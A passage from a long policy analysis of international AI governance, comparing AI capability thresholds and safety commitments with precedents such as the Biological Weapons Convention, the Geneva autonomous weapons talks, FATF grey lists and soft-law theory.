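Belfield wanted governments to develop AI safeguards through the summits. Testing institutes would agree on technical methods, while ministers would use the meetings to share evidence and bring national rules closer together. He saw the Seoul plan for thresholds as a key next step, and expected later summits to turn such agreements into explicit standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the policies they had promised, and data centre inspections would come last. He also suggested a permanent secretariat to keep work going between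 summits and follow up on companies' commitments.

The institutes have made progress with joint tests, but the February 2025 summit in Paris dropped the plan for thresholds. Belfield's comparison with the early IAEA helps explain why the political half of his plan stalled. The 1970 committee had a treaty deadline, an experienced secretariat and a narrow question. Industrial states also had a reason to stay until the end, because the result would bind them if they ratified the NPT. The Seoul ministers had only a deadline, and missing it had no legal consequences for governments.

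A summit could still copy what the IAEA did in 1977. Ministers could keep a vague phrase such as "severe risk" and appoint a standing group of technical experts to propose provisional numbers for it, with a date for revising them. The group would not need the power to inspect anyone, but its numbers would have less effect than the IAEA's, because IAEA inspectors follow the agency's guidelines when using access rights that states have already granted by treaty. The IAEA did not have a model agreement for comprehensive inspections until more than a decade after its founding. Belfield also thought an AI agency would be more likely to consist of US allies than to include China, in which case it could not count the chips or test the models of the United States' strongest competitor.

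## What happens when states cannot agree on a definition?

The chemical, nuclear and export control negotiations all produced a list or a number, but they are not a representative sample. Governments banned biological weapons more than fifty years ago but have never agreed on which microbes to list. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and did not agree on a description of them until September 2026.

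### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and has almost 190 members, bans developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Negotiators later applied the same idea, known as the general purpose criterion, to chemical weapons. But the biological convention has no schedules of controlled agents, no quantity limits and no inspectors.

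Governments had little use for a list of biological agents when they wrote the Biological Weapons Convention, because there would be no inspectors to use it. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. The United States did not insist on them, since President Nixon had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military value in it.

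Biology also makes quantities a poor guide. A bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food, multiply a millionfold in ten hours, so a laboratory with one legal vial could soon have a large amount. The IAEA can plan inspections around 8 kg of plutonium because plutonium does not reproduce. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, and researchers keep them to develop vaccines.

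The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The programme was illegal with or without a list of banned agents, but the other members had no routine way to detect it.

### The protocol talks of 1995–2001

Members began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the missing verification measures. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities, including some that worked with listed agents. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of declared sites and investigated suspected breaches. The list of agents, like the chemical schedules, would not have limited what the treaty banned.

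Russia also wanted definitions of key terms and threshold quantities for agents. Many Western delegations feared that these would weaken the ban. If the protocol set a limit of 5 grams, for example, a government with 4 grams of an agent could claim to be complying, regardless of what it planned to do with the agent.

The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July. He argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that they would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The members' review conference was suspended for a year, and the protocol was never revived. The list was still contentious in 2001, but the United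 States objected to the whole system of declarations and visits, so better wording would not have satisfied it.

Governments could list dangerous microbes when they wanted to. The Australia Group has a common list for export control, and the United States has its own list of agents that laboratories must register to hold. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its members must limit their stocks and declare most production. No treaty creates similar duties for anthrax. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1987 to exchange annual reports, but the promise is not legally binding and many do not send one.

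The lack of reporting rules matters most in ambiguous cases. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomb broke the treaty. A list and a threshold could have required the United States to declare some of the work before journalists found it, though they would not have settled that disagreement.

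### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Informal meetings began in 2014, and the parties set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a text.

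According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most widely used definition of autonomous weapons came from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, points out that this includes weapons a person supervises and can override.

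Other governments defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. In 2018 China proposed a definition under which a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. That year it also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. A ban based on its definition would have restricted China very little, because an army would hardly want a weapon with all five characteristics.

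The expert group's working text was closer to the American approach. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In September 2026 the group replaced "functionally integrated" with a reference to components "operating together" and added that the system must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

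The table applies four of these definitions to existing weapons. Lawyers could contest several of the entries.

| Weapon | US, 2012 | China, 2018 | Working text, December 2025 | Agreed text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot chooses every target | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically | In, as a supervised weapon | Out, because the crew can stop it | In | Probably in, because it could also hit a crewed aircraft |
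| Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them | In | Out, because it does not learn | In | In if it hunts for any radar of a certain type |
| Landmine set off by pressure | Out, because the directive exempts mines | Out | Unclear whether a mine "selects" a target | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Out | Out | Out | Out if the officer decides, but possibly in if it feeds an autonomous weapon |

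The last row matters because armies already use such software. SIPRI notes that Israel has reportedly used it in Gaza and that the working text would not cover it. The change of wording in September may have made this exclusion less clear. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "functionally integrated" limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. That would have excluded a weather station, because a missile battery can fire without its data. But a sensor or a data centre could be "operating together" with a weapon for one attack and not the next, so nobody could say in advance exactly what the weapon system consists of. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the two phrases meant the same thing.

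The chair also put some interpretations on record before the text was adopted. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on a system's capability and that the group had rejected proposals based on the purpose of its design. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves. The same Harpy drone is therefore an autonomous weapon if a commander sends it to destroy any air defence radar in a valley, but apparently not if she sends it against one particular battery that her staff have identified.

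### From the September text to the November conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The session formally ended on Friday 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock so that talks could continue. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

Governments disagreed about what they had achieved. At a meeting the next week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United States called the definition flexible and clear, and said that such agreement had "long eluded us". Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France said more work was needed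 on subjects including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The December draft had contained provisions on both.

By then more than 70 states regarded the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting those negotiations at the November review conference. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

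Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A proposed "protocol", the usual form for binding rules under the convention, had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties have until 2028 to elaborate this possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding.

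### Military AI summits with looser terms

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. Governments discussed military AI in general, from logistics to targeting, and did not try to settle which systems were autonomous weapons. During the first summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It describes AI loosely, as machines doing tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is broad enough to include a chess program. The endorsing states say they should review weapons for legality, test systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

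| Text | States behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 on Spain's list | No | No |
| Geneva expert group's report, September 2026 | Consensus in a forum of 128 parties | Yes | Yes |

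At the REAIM summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present initially signed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), according to Waldersee's (2026) Dawn article, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The number of signatories had reached 40 when RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, wrote about the summit, and the Spanish foreign ministry's page for the declaration lists 45. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

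These meetings had a clearer effect on diplomacy than on weapons. States that endorsed the American declaration met in 2024 and formed working groups to compare practices. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it that December. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the UN process that followed as more formal and more inclusive of states. Examples of a government altering or giving up a weapon because of a REAIM text are much harder to find.

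### Disputes over words and disputes over interests

Governments may argue about a definition because they do not want the rule that would follow from it. The autonomous weapons talks fit this explanation well. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named the definition as one of the main disagreements and said the group might not reach consensus. The group did reach consensus, and the United States praised the result. Eleven weeks later, the United States and Russia still would not commit to binding rules. If the definition had been the real obstacle, settling it should have brought them closer to a treaty.

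The low stakes may have made the definition possible. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and the definition was only descriptive. It also repeated that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Governments might likewise agree easily on a definition of a dangerous AI capability while it has no consequences, then reopen the argument once a threshold could delay one of their own companies' models.

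But states can disagree over wording even when they agree on what to control. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement broadly agreed that they wanted to control spyware, but they wrote a definition that also covered the daily work of security researchers. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that a practical definition, divided into categories, would be a better way to regulate autonomous weapons effectively. A government that might accept limits on weapons that hunt people still needs to know whether those limits would cover its ships' defensive guns.

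States can also agree on conduct first and define the terms later. The biological convention shows that this can work for a prohibition, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons even though members never listed the agents. The military AI summits are weaker evidence, because their loose terms did not keep the support of the United States or China in 2026, while both supported the much more detailed Geneva text. Negotiators in Geneva also kept a definition and dropped some of the rules on how to use the weapons, which is the opposite of putting conduct first.

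Agreeing on conduct first is most promising when officials can recognise the conduct without measuring anything. They can check whether a developer tested a model before release, published the results and reported a serious incident, even if they disagree about which score indicates danger. They cannot enforce a duty to hold back dangerous models in the same way, because someone must first decide which models are dangerous.

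## Can a definition that binds nobody change behaviour?

Governments sometimes keep promises that no court could enforce. In 1979 President Carter signed the SALT II treaty, which limited strategic nuclear weapons, but the United States never ratified it. As Guzman and Meyer (2010) recount in *International Soft Law*, the Reagan administration gave up on ratification in 1982 but promised to respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries applied the treaty's rules for several years, though each accused the other of violations. The Seoul ministers' plan for AI thresholds had no legal force either, and it produced no thresholds by its deadline.

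### Why states choose informal agreements

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that governments choose informal agreements to avoid a visible national pledge or a ratification fight, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change or renounce the terms. Such agreements can still cover grave matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

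Guzman and Meyer add that breaking a treaty hurts every party. The violator loses some of its reputation, which doesn't benefit the other side, and retaliation hurts both. States that expect occasional breaches may therefore prefer a weaker promise. They may also prefer a weaker promise if they suspect that the current rule will turn out to be wrong, because a state can depart from a non-binding rule and prompt the others to follow. The United States tried something like this in 2020 with the missile regime's limits on drones.

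A rule can draw strength from legal force, from precision, and from an outside body that states appoint to interpret it or check compliance. It can have one of these without the others. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no list of banned agents and no inspectors, while the Wassenaar export control lists are precise but not legally binding. The Seoul ministers' pledge was weak in all three respects, so governments could make a later version considerably stronger without turning it into a treaty.

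Imprecision can also do harm. Lipson cites the Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972, which wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Two governments would also have a pseudoagreement if they endorsed the words "meaningfully assist" but reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

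### The pull of an obvious number

A number can influence people who have no duty to accept it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to divide $100 with a partner they could not talk to. Each wrote down a claim, and both got nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six of the 40 people claimed $50. In another problem, someone had lost $16, and the finder and the owner could not agree on a reward. A mediator who had no power over them suggested a $5 reward. All 15 people who played the two roles accepted his suggestion.

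Schelling thought that negotiators who can talk to each other behave in much the same way. Both sides would usually accept any of a range of outcomes rather than have no deal, so they need a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A round number or a precedent can provide one, even if the only argument for it is "If not here, where?" For example, governments discussed complicated formulas for funding UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, at length before settling on 1 per cent of gross national product.

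Such outcomes are now called focal points, and several numbers in AI policy and export control look like them. New York's law uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's, and six governments adopted the same 34-qubit limit for quantum computers. A summit could influence national rules just by making one reasonable number conspicuous. Schelling also noticed that a party that dislikes the obvious answer can resist it by offering several definitions of every term until the original suggestion no longer stands out.

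Limits that mark a difference in kind are easier to maintain than limits set along a scale. In his Nobel lecture of 2005, Schelling recalled President Eisenhower saying in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Yet no American president has used them in war since 1945. A rule of "no nuclear weapons" avoids the argument about size that "only small ones" would invite. Most AI capability thresholds lack this advantage because they are matters of degree. The cyber minimum that Anterola and colleagues proposed comes closer, because it depends on whether a model can complete a simulated attack at all.

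Focal points work best when everyone would rather match the others than go their own way. In such cases, according to Guzman and Meyer, any method of picking a focal point will produce compliance. Druzin (2016), in *Why does Soft Law have any Power anyway?*, describes how adoption can reinforce itself, since a standard becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. A common format for reporting test results fits well, because an institute gains more from using it once ten others do. Holding back a profitable model does not fit, because each developer would like its competitors to wait while it goes ahead.

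### What a good compliance record can hide

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law found that states mostly keep their agreements, with little enforcement. They concluded that breaches usually come from ambiguous wording or limited capacity, and that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion.

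States choose which agreements to sign, and they may comply because they promised little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who cuts music funding and then counts the mistakes at concerts. Her district's orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before and make no more mistakes than those in the next district, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

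Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each gains if both cut them, but gains more in the short run if it cheats. As the cuts get larger, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With the paper's example figures, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

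SALT II is open to the same objection. Reagan, who observed it, complained in 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race".

The same logic applies to promises by AI companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a safety framework would cost a company $1 million, and that criticism for not publishing one would cost it $5 million in lost business. It will publish. If it could then earn $2 billion by releasing a model that it promised in the framework to withhold, and the criticism would cost it $200 million, it has a strong reason to release the model. A perfect record of publishing frameworks would therefore be no evidence that the company would follow them.

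### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a useful test because it also began with a summit declaration. G7 leaders created it in Paris in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. OXIO's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* notes that the leaders created it in one very short paragraph, and that for decades FATF was formally a temporary body whose mandate its members kept renewing. Unlike the Seoul ministers, the G7 leaders appointed someone to do the work. France was to call the first meeting, and the group was to report by April 1990. Eight other countries joined the original members, according to FATF.

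FATF's recommendations cover, for example, which crimes a country must prosecute and what banks must find out about their customers. FATF (2010) wrote in *20 years of the FATF Recommendations* that they "are not binding instruments under international law", although pressure to adopt them had grown.

Much of that pressure comes from peer reviews, called mutual evaluations. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, compares a country's laws with the recommendations. The team then visits to find out whether the laws work, for instance by asking how many launderers the authorities have convicted and how much money they have confiscated. It grades the country on both its laws and how well they work. Members discuss the draft before FATF publishes it, which makes it harder for reviewers to go easy on a friendly government.

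FATF may put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems by set dates and accept closer monitoring. FATF asks other countries to take precautions against those on the "blacklist". The grey list had 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the blacklist, and that a US Treasury agency told American banks to consider the lists when reviewing their own policies.

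#### Does listing work?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that the lists work through the market. Foreign banks treat a listed country as riskier and reduce their business there. The country's own banks then lobby their government for the missing laws. A UCLA summary of Morse's later book describes the resulting improvements in compliance as deep and significant. If that is right, FATF is a counterexample to the view that agreements without legal force achieve only what states would have done anyway.

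Evidence on whether grey-listing reduces capital flows is mixed. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that it causes a large, statistically significant fall in the capital entering a country. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported preliminary results that cast doubt on the market explanation. The effect is hard to isolate. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Verastegui Lira (2026) points out that grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction and that firms may adjust during the evaluation. A study that measured only the weeks after the announcement could miss much of the effect.

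Laws could still change for other reasons, such as officials' embarrassment before their peers. Prickett (2026) reports in *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the DRC* that the four countries that left the list in October had first strengthened their financial crime regimes. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the list and that FATF warned it about slow reform. The evidence that FATF changes national law is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of how it does so. It is harder to establish whether the new laws reduce money laundering.

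Some of FATF's non-binding rules have also become binding. In FATF's thirtieth-anniversary report in 2019, its president, Marshall Billingslea, credited members with securing UN Security Council Resolution 2462. He said the resolution made it binding on countries to criminalise all terrorist financing, which was already a FATF principle.

#### Could AI have a grey list?

Governments could copy FATF's peer reviews fairly easily. Officials from three countries could visit a fourth and check whether it tests frontier models before release, has staff who can do this, and receives reports of serious incidents. Like FATF's reviewers, they would mostly examine laws and institutions, so they could begin before anyone had agreed on a capability threshold.

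FATF's lists would be harder to copy. Neither list includes a G7 country or China. Downs and colleagues quote Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of the scholars they criticise, as saying that sanctions tend to succeed against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries. A small country that loses access to American banks has to respond, but the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI, don't depend on outsiders in that way. Listing individual developers might work better, since large customers and insurers could refuse to deal with a company that reviewers had marked as unsafe. However, they would need a reason to act on the listing. Banks have a reason to heed FATF's warnings because ignoring them risks trouble with their own regulators.

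### What companies did after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments asked companies to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. Twelve had published frameworks by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The eight that had not were all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI), IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. The count was also eight in November 2025, so the December figures show no progress since then. Mistral still signed the Paris Declaration the following November.

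A count of twelve out of twenty does not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind days before the Seoul summit, so these three would have had frameworks anyway. The other nine published theirs after the summit. Some might have done so without the pledge, but the timing suggests that it affected companies outside the leading group.

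| Promise in Seoul | What companies did | What later rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Twelve of 20 had done so by December 2025 | The EU code, California and New York all call for one |
| Set thresholds | Nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds | All three call for thresholds or similar assessments, but developers choose the levels |
| Explain changes publicly | Anthropic did so in February 2026 | California requires published reasons within 30 days |
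| Hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Anthropic weakened its promise to pause; OpenAI paused some work on Astra | The EU code lets developers proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable; the state laws hold them to their own frameworks |

Voluntary thresholds have affected some decisions about models. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its security and its defences against misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. The next year OpenAI took a more expensive step by pausing Astra.

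#### Weakened promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, reasoning that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind those that carried on. This is the temptation in the tariff model. Most signatories published a framework, which required little sacrifice. Pausing requires far more, and Anthropic now promises it only under certain conditions.

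Under the commitments, as reproduced in AGORA, signatories could revise their approaches if they published their reasons. Anthropic did both, so it followed the rule on revisions while weakening a promise the rule was supposed to protect. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic AI risks. He worried that without a clear line between safe and unsafe, risk could rise gradually, with no single step causing enough alarm to stop it.

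OpenAI had also loosened its rules. Its April 2025 framework removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes commercial sense, but it lets the least careful leading developer weaken the others' safeguards.

In China, too, companies have signed domestic safety pledges, but few have published their test results. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before release. A survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack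 capabilities without releasing the findings.

### From promises to laws

The commitments had a more lasting effect on legislation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the companies' frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own thresholds now breaks the law. New York's similar requirement takes effect in January 2027.

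It is harder to say how much of this came from Seoul. Anthropic and METR had developed the model together the year before, and legislators could have copied it directly. The summit probably helped by getting twenty companies to endorse what a few were already doing, which made it difficult for the industry to call the requirement unworkable.

Legislators also added duties that the commitments lacked. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Under the EU code, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

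Legislators also copied the weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for developers to assess severe risks but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU code specifies "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. A company can also lower its own threshold and then comply with the new one. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million under California's law and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither fine would change the decision in the invented example of a model worth $2 billion.

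### Binding red lines or voluntary standards first?

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, with strong enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA was one of the organisers. By early December 2026 governments had reached no agreement.

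Supporters of red lines regard some dangers as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. The record since Seoul also supports their case. Eight signatories failed to keep even the easy promise, and the company that first published a policy of this kind later said that it could not keep the hardest part alone. Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson and want China to write such policies into binding rules.

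Supporters of starting with voluntary standards answer that governments cannot yet write a good law. Holden Karnofsky, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, favours "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model gains a certain capability. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still accept such a promise. Companies can also test thresholds and discard the bad ones before legislators make any compulsory. A treaty written in 2023 might have based its threshold on training computation, which has turned out to be a poor guide to what models can do.

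Advocates of red lines can reply that the trial period has already lasted three years, and that companies have used it to learn which promises they dislike as well as which ones work. The Global Call also asks governments to build on companies' existing commitments and enforce them. Voluntary standards can take a long time to become binding. FATF took up terrorist financing in 2001, but the Security Council resolution that Billingslea praised came only in 2019.

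The other side reasonably answers that a binding text is only as useful as the means of checking it. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, and the other members could not prove it. A red line on biological weapons would also leave open what counts as meaningful help from an AI system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which supporters might cite, is easier to check because its inspectors can identify a molecule. AI testers have no equally reliable method for most capabilities.

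Each side has the stronger case for a different kind of promise. Voluntary agreement has worked fairly well for publishing frameworks, and it should work for test formats, since developers and institutes both gain from using the same ones. Legislators have little reason to delay making those duties binding, and some have already begun. Promises to hold back a valuable model need enforcement, as Anthropic's retreat suggests, because whoever keeps them first bears the cost. Cyberattack is the best candidate for an early binding red line, since government testers can already run a model against a hardened network and record whether it gets in.

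## Could the major powers now agree on a common list, and where?

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Britain said publicly that advanced AI needed some limits. They disagreed about who should write the limits and whether the limits should apply worldwide. Their statements leave room for a short common list of incidents that governments would report to each other. A common list of capability thresholds is further off, because the United States opposes global rules and China is outside the network in which government testers compare methods.

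### What each government would accept

The Trump administration objects to international institutions more than to safety measures. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later the United States held the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges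 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The administration does accept voluntary commitments by companies. On 29 September developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

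The accord includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Declaration in November. The accord's effect on a common list depends on what the January standards contain. If they cover only management, an auditor could confirm that a named executive approved a release and never check whether the model was dangerous. If they include tests and scores, other governments could copy them, as six governments adopted the same limit for quantum computers.

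China calls for shared governance of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi asked for common rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports. In Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, the kind of body the United States opposes.

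China's record is less clear than its speeches. It has endorsed broad summit declarations, but it did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement or the Paris Declaration of November 2026. It may dislike texts drafted by a smaller group, or specific commitments on severe risks. The declarations it endorsed contain no thresholds, so its signatures do not show which explanation is right.

The European Union already has binding rules, and its code of practice asks developers to define capability tiers for four severe risks. A common list with different categories would create extra work for companies and regulators, so the EU has a reason to prefer one that fits its code.

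India signed the Seoul statement but did not revive the statement's plan for thresholds when it hosted the 2026 summit. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India is not in the International Network of testing bodies, and China has kept it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years. It therefore has reason to distrust technical lists that other countries write, and would probably want to help draft a common list and have access to the testing tools.

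Britain wants the widest possible agreement soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

| Government | What it has accepted | What stands in the way | A list it might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
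| United States | Talks with China, an incident channel, voluntary company commitments | Opposition to new bodies and global regulation | One that existing institutes maintain |
| China | Broad declarations, talks with the United States | No signature yet on a text about thresholds | One that it helps to write |
| European Union | Binding duties for developers, the Seoul plan | Little room to depart from its own law | One that fits its code of practice |
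| India | Voluntary measures, the Seoul plan | Greater interest in access than in severe risks | One that comes with tools and training |
| United Kingdom | The Seoul plan, the Paris Declaration | Few frontier developers of its own | Almost any that includes the United States and China |

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

On 23 September three AI executives and Yoshua Bengio briefed the Security Council. Xinhua reports that Bengio wanted governments to share a definition of incidents and a mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents, and for common measures of capability. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new vulnerabilities.

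Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation in three areas. He would start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would also develop ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, they would adopt common testing standards for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of incidents relevant to global security.

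The ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be the easiest of these to sign, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing them by any means. For the same reason, it would add little unless governments also said what a developer must do when a model could help someone break the ban. Governments would then again have to decide how much help is too much.

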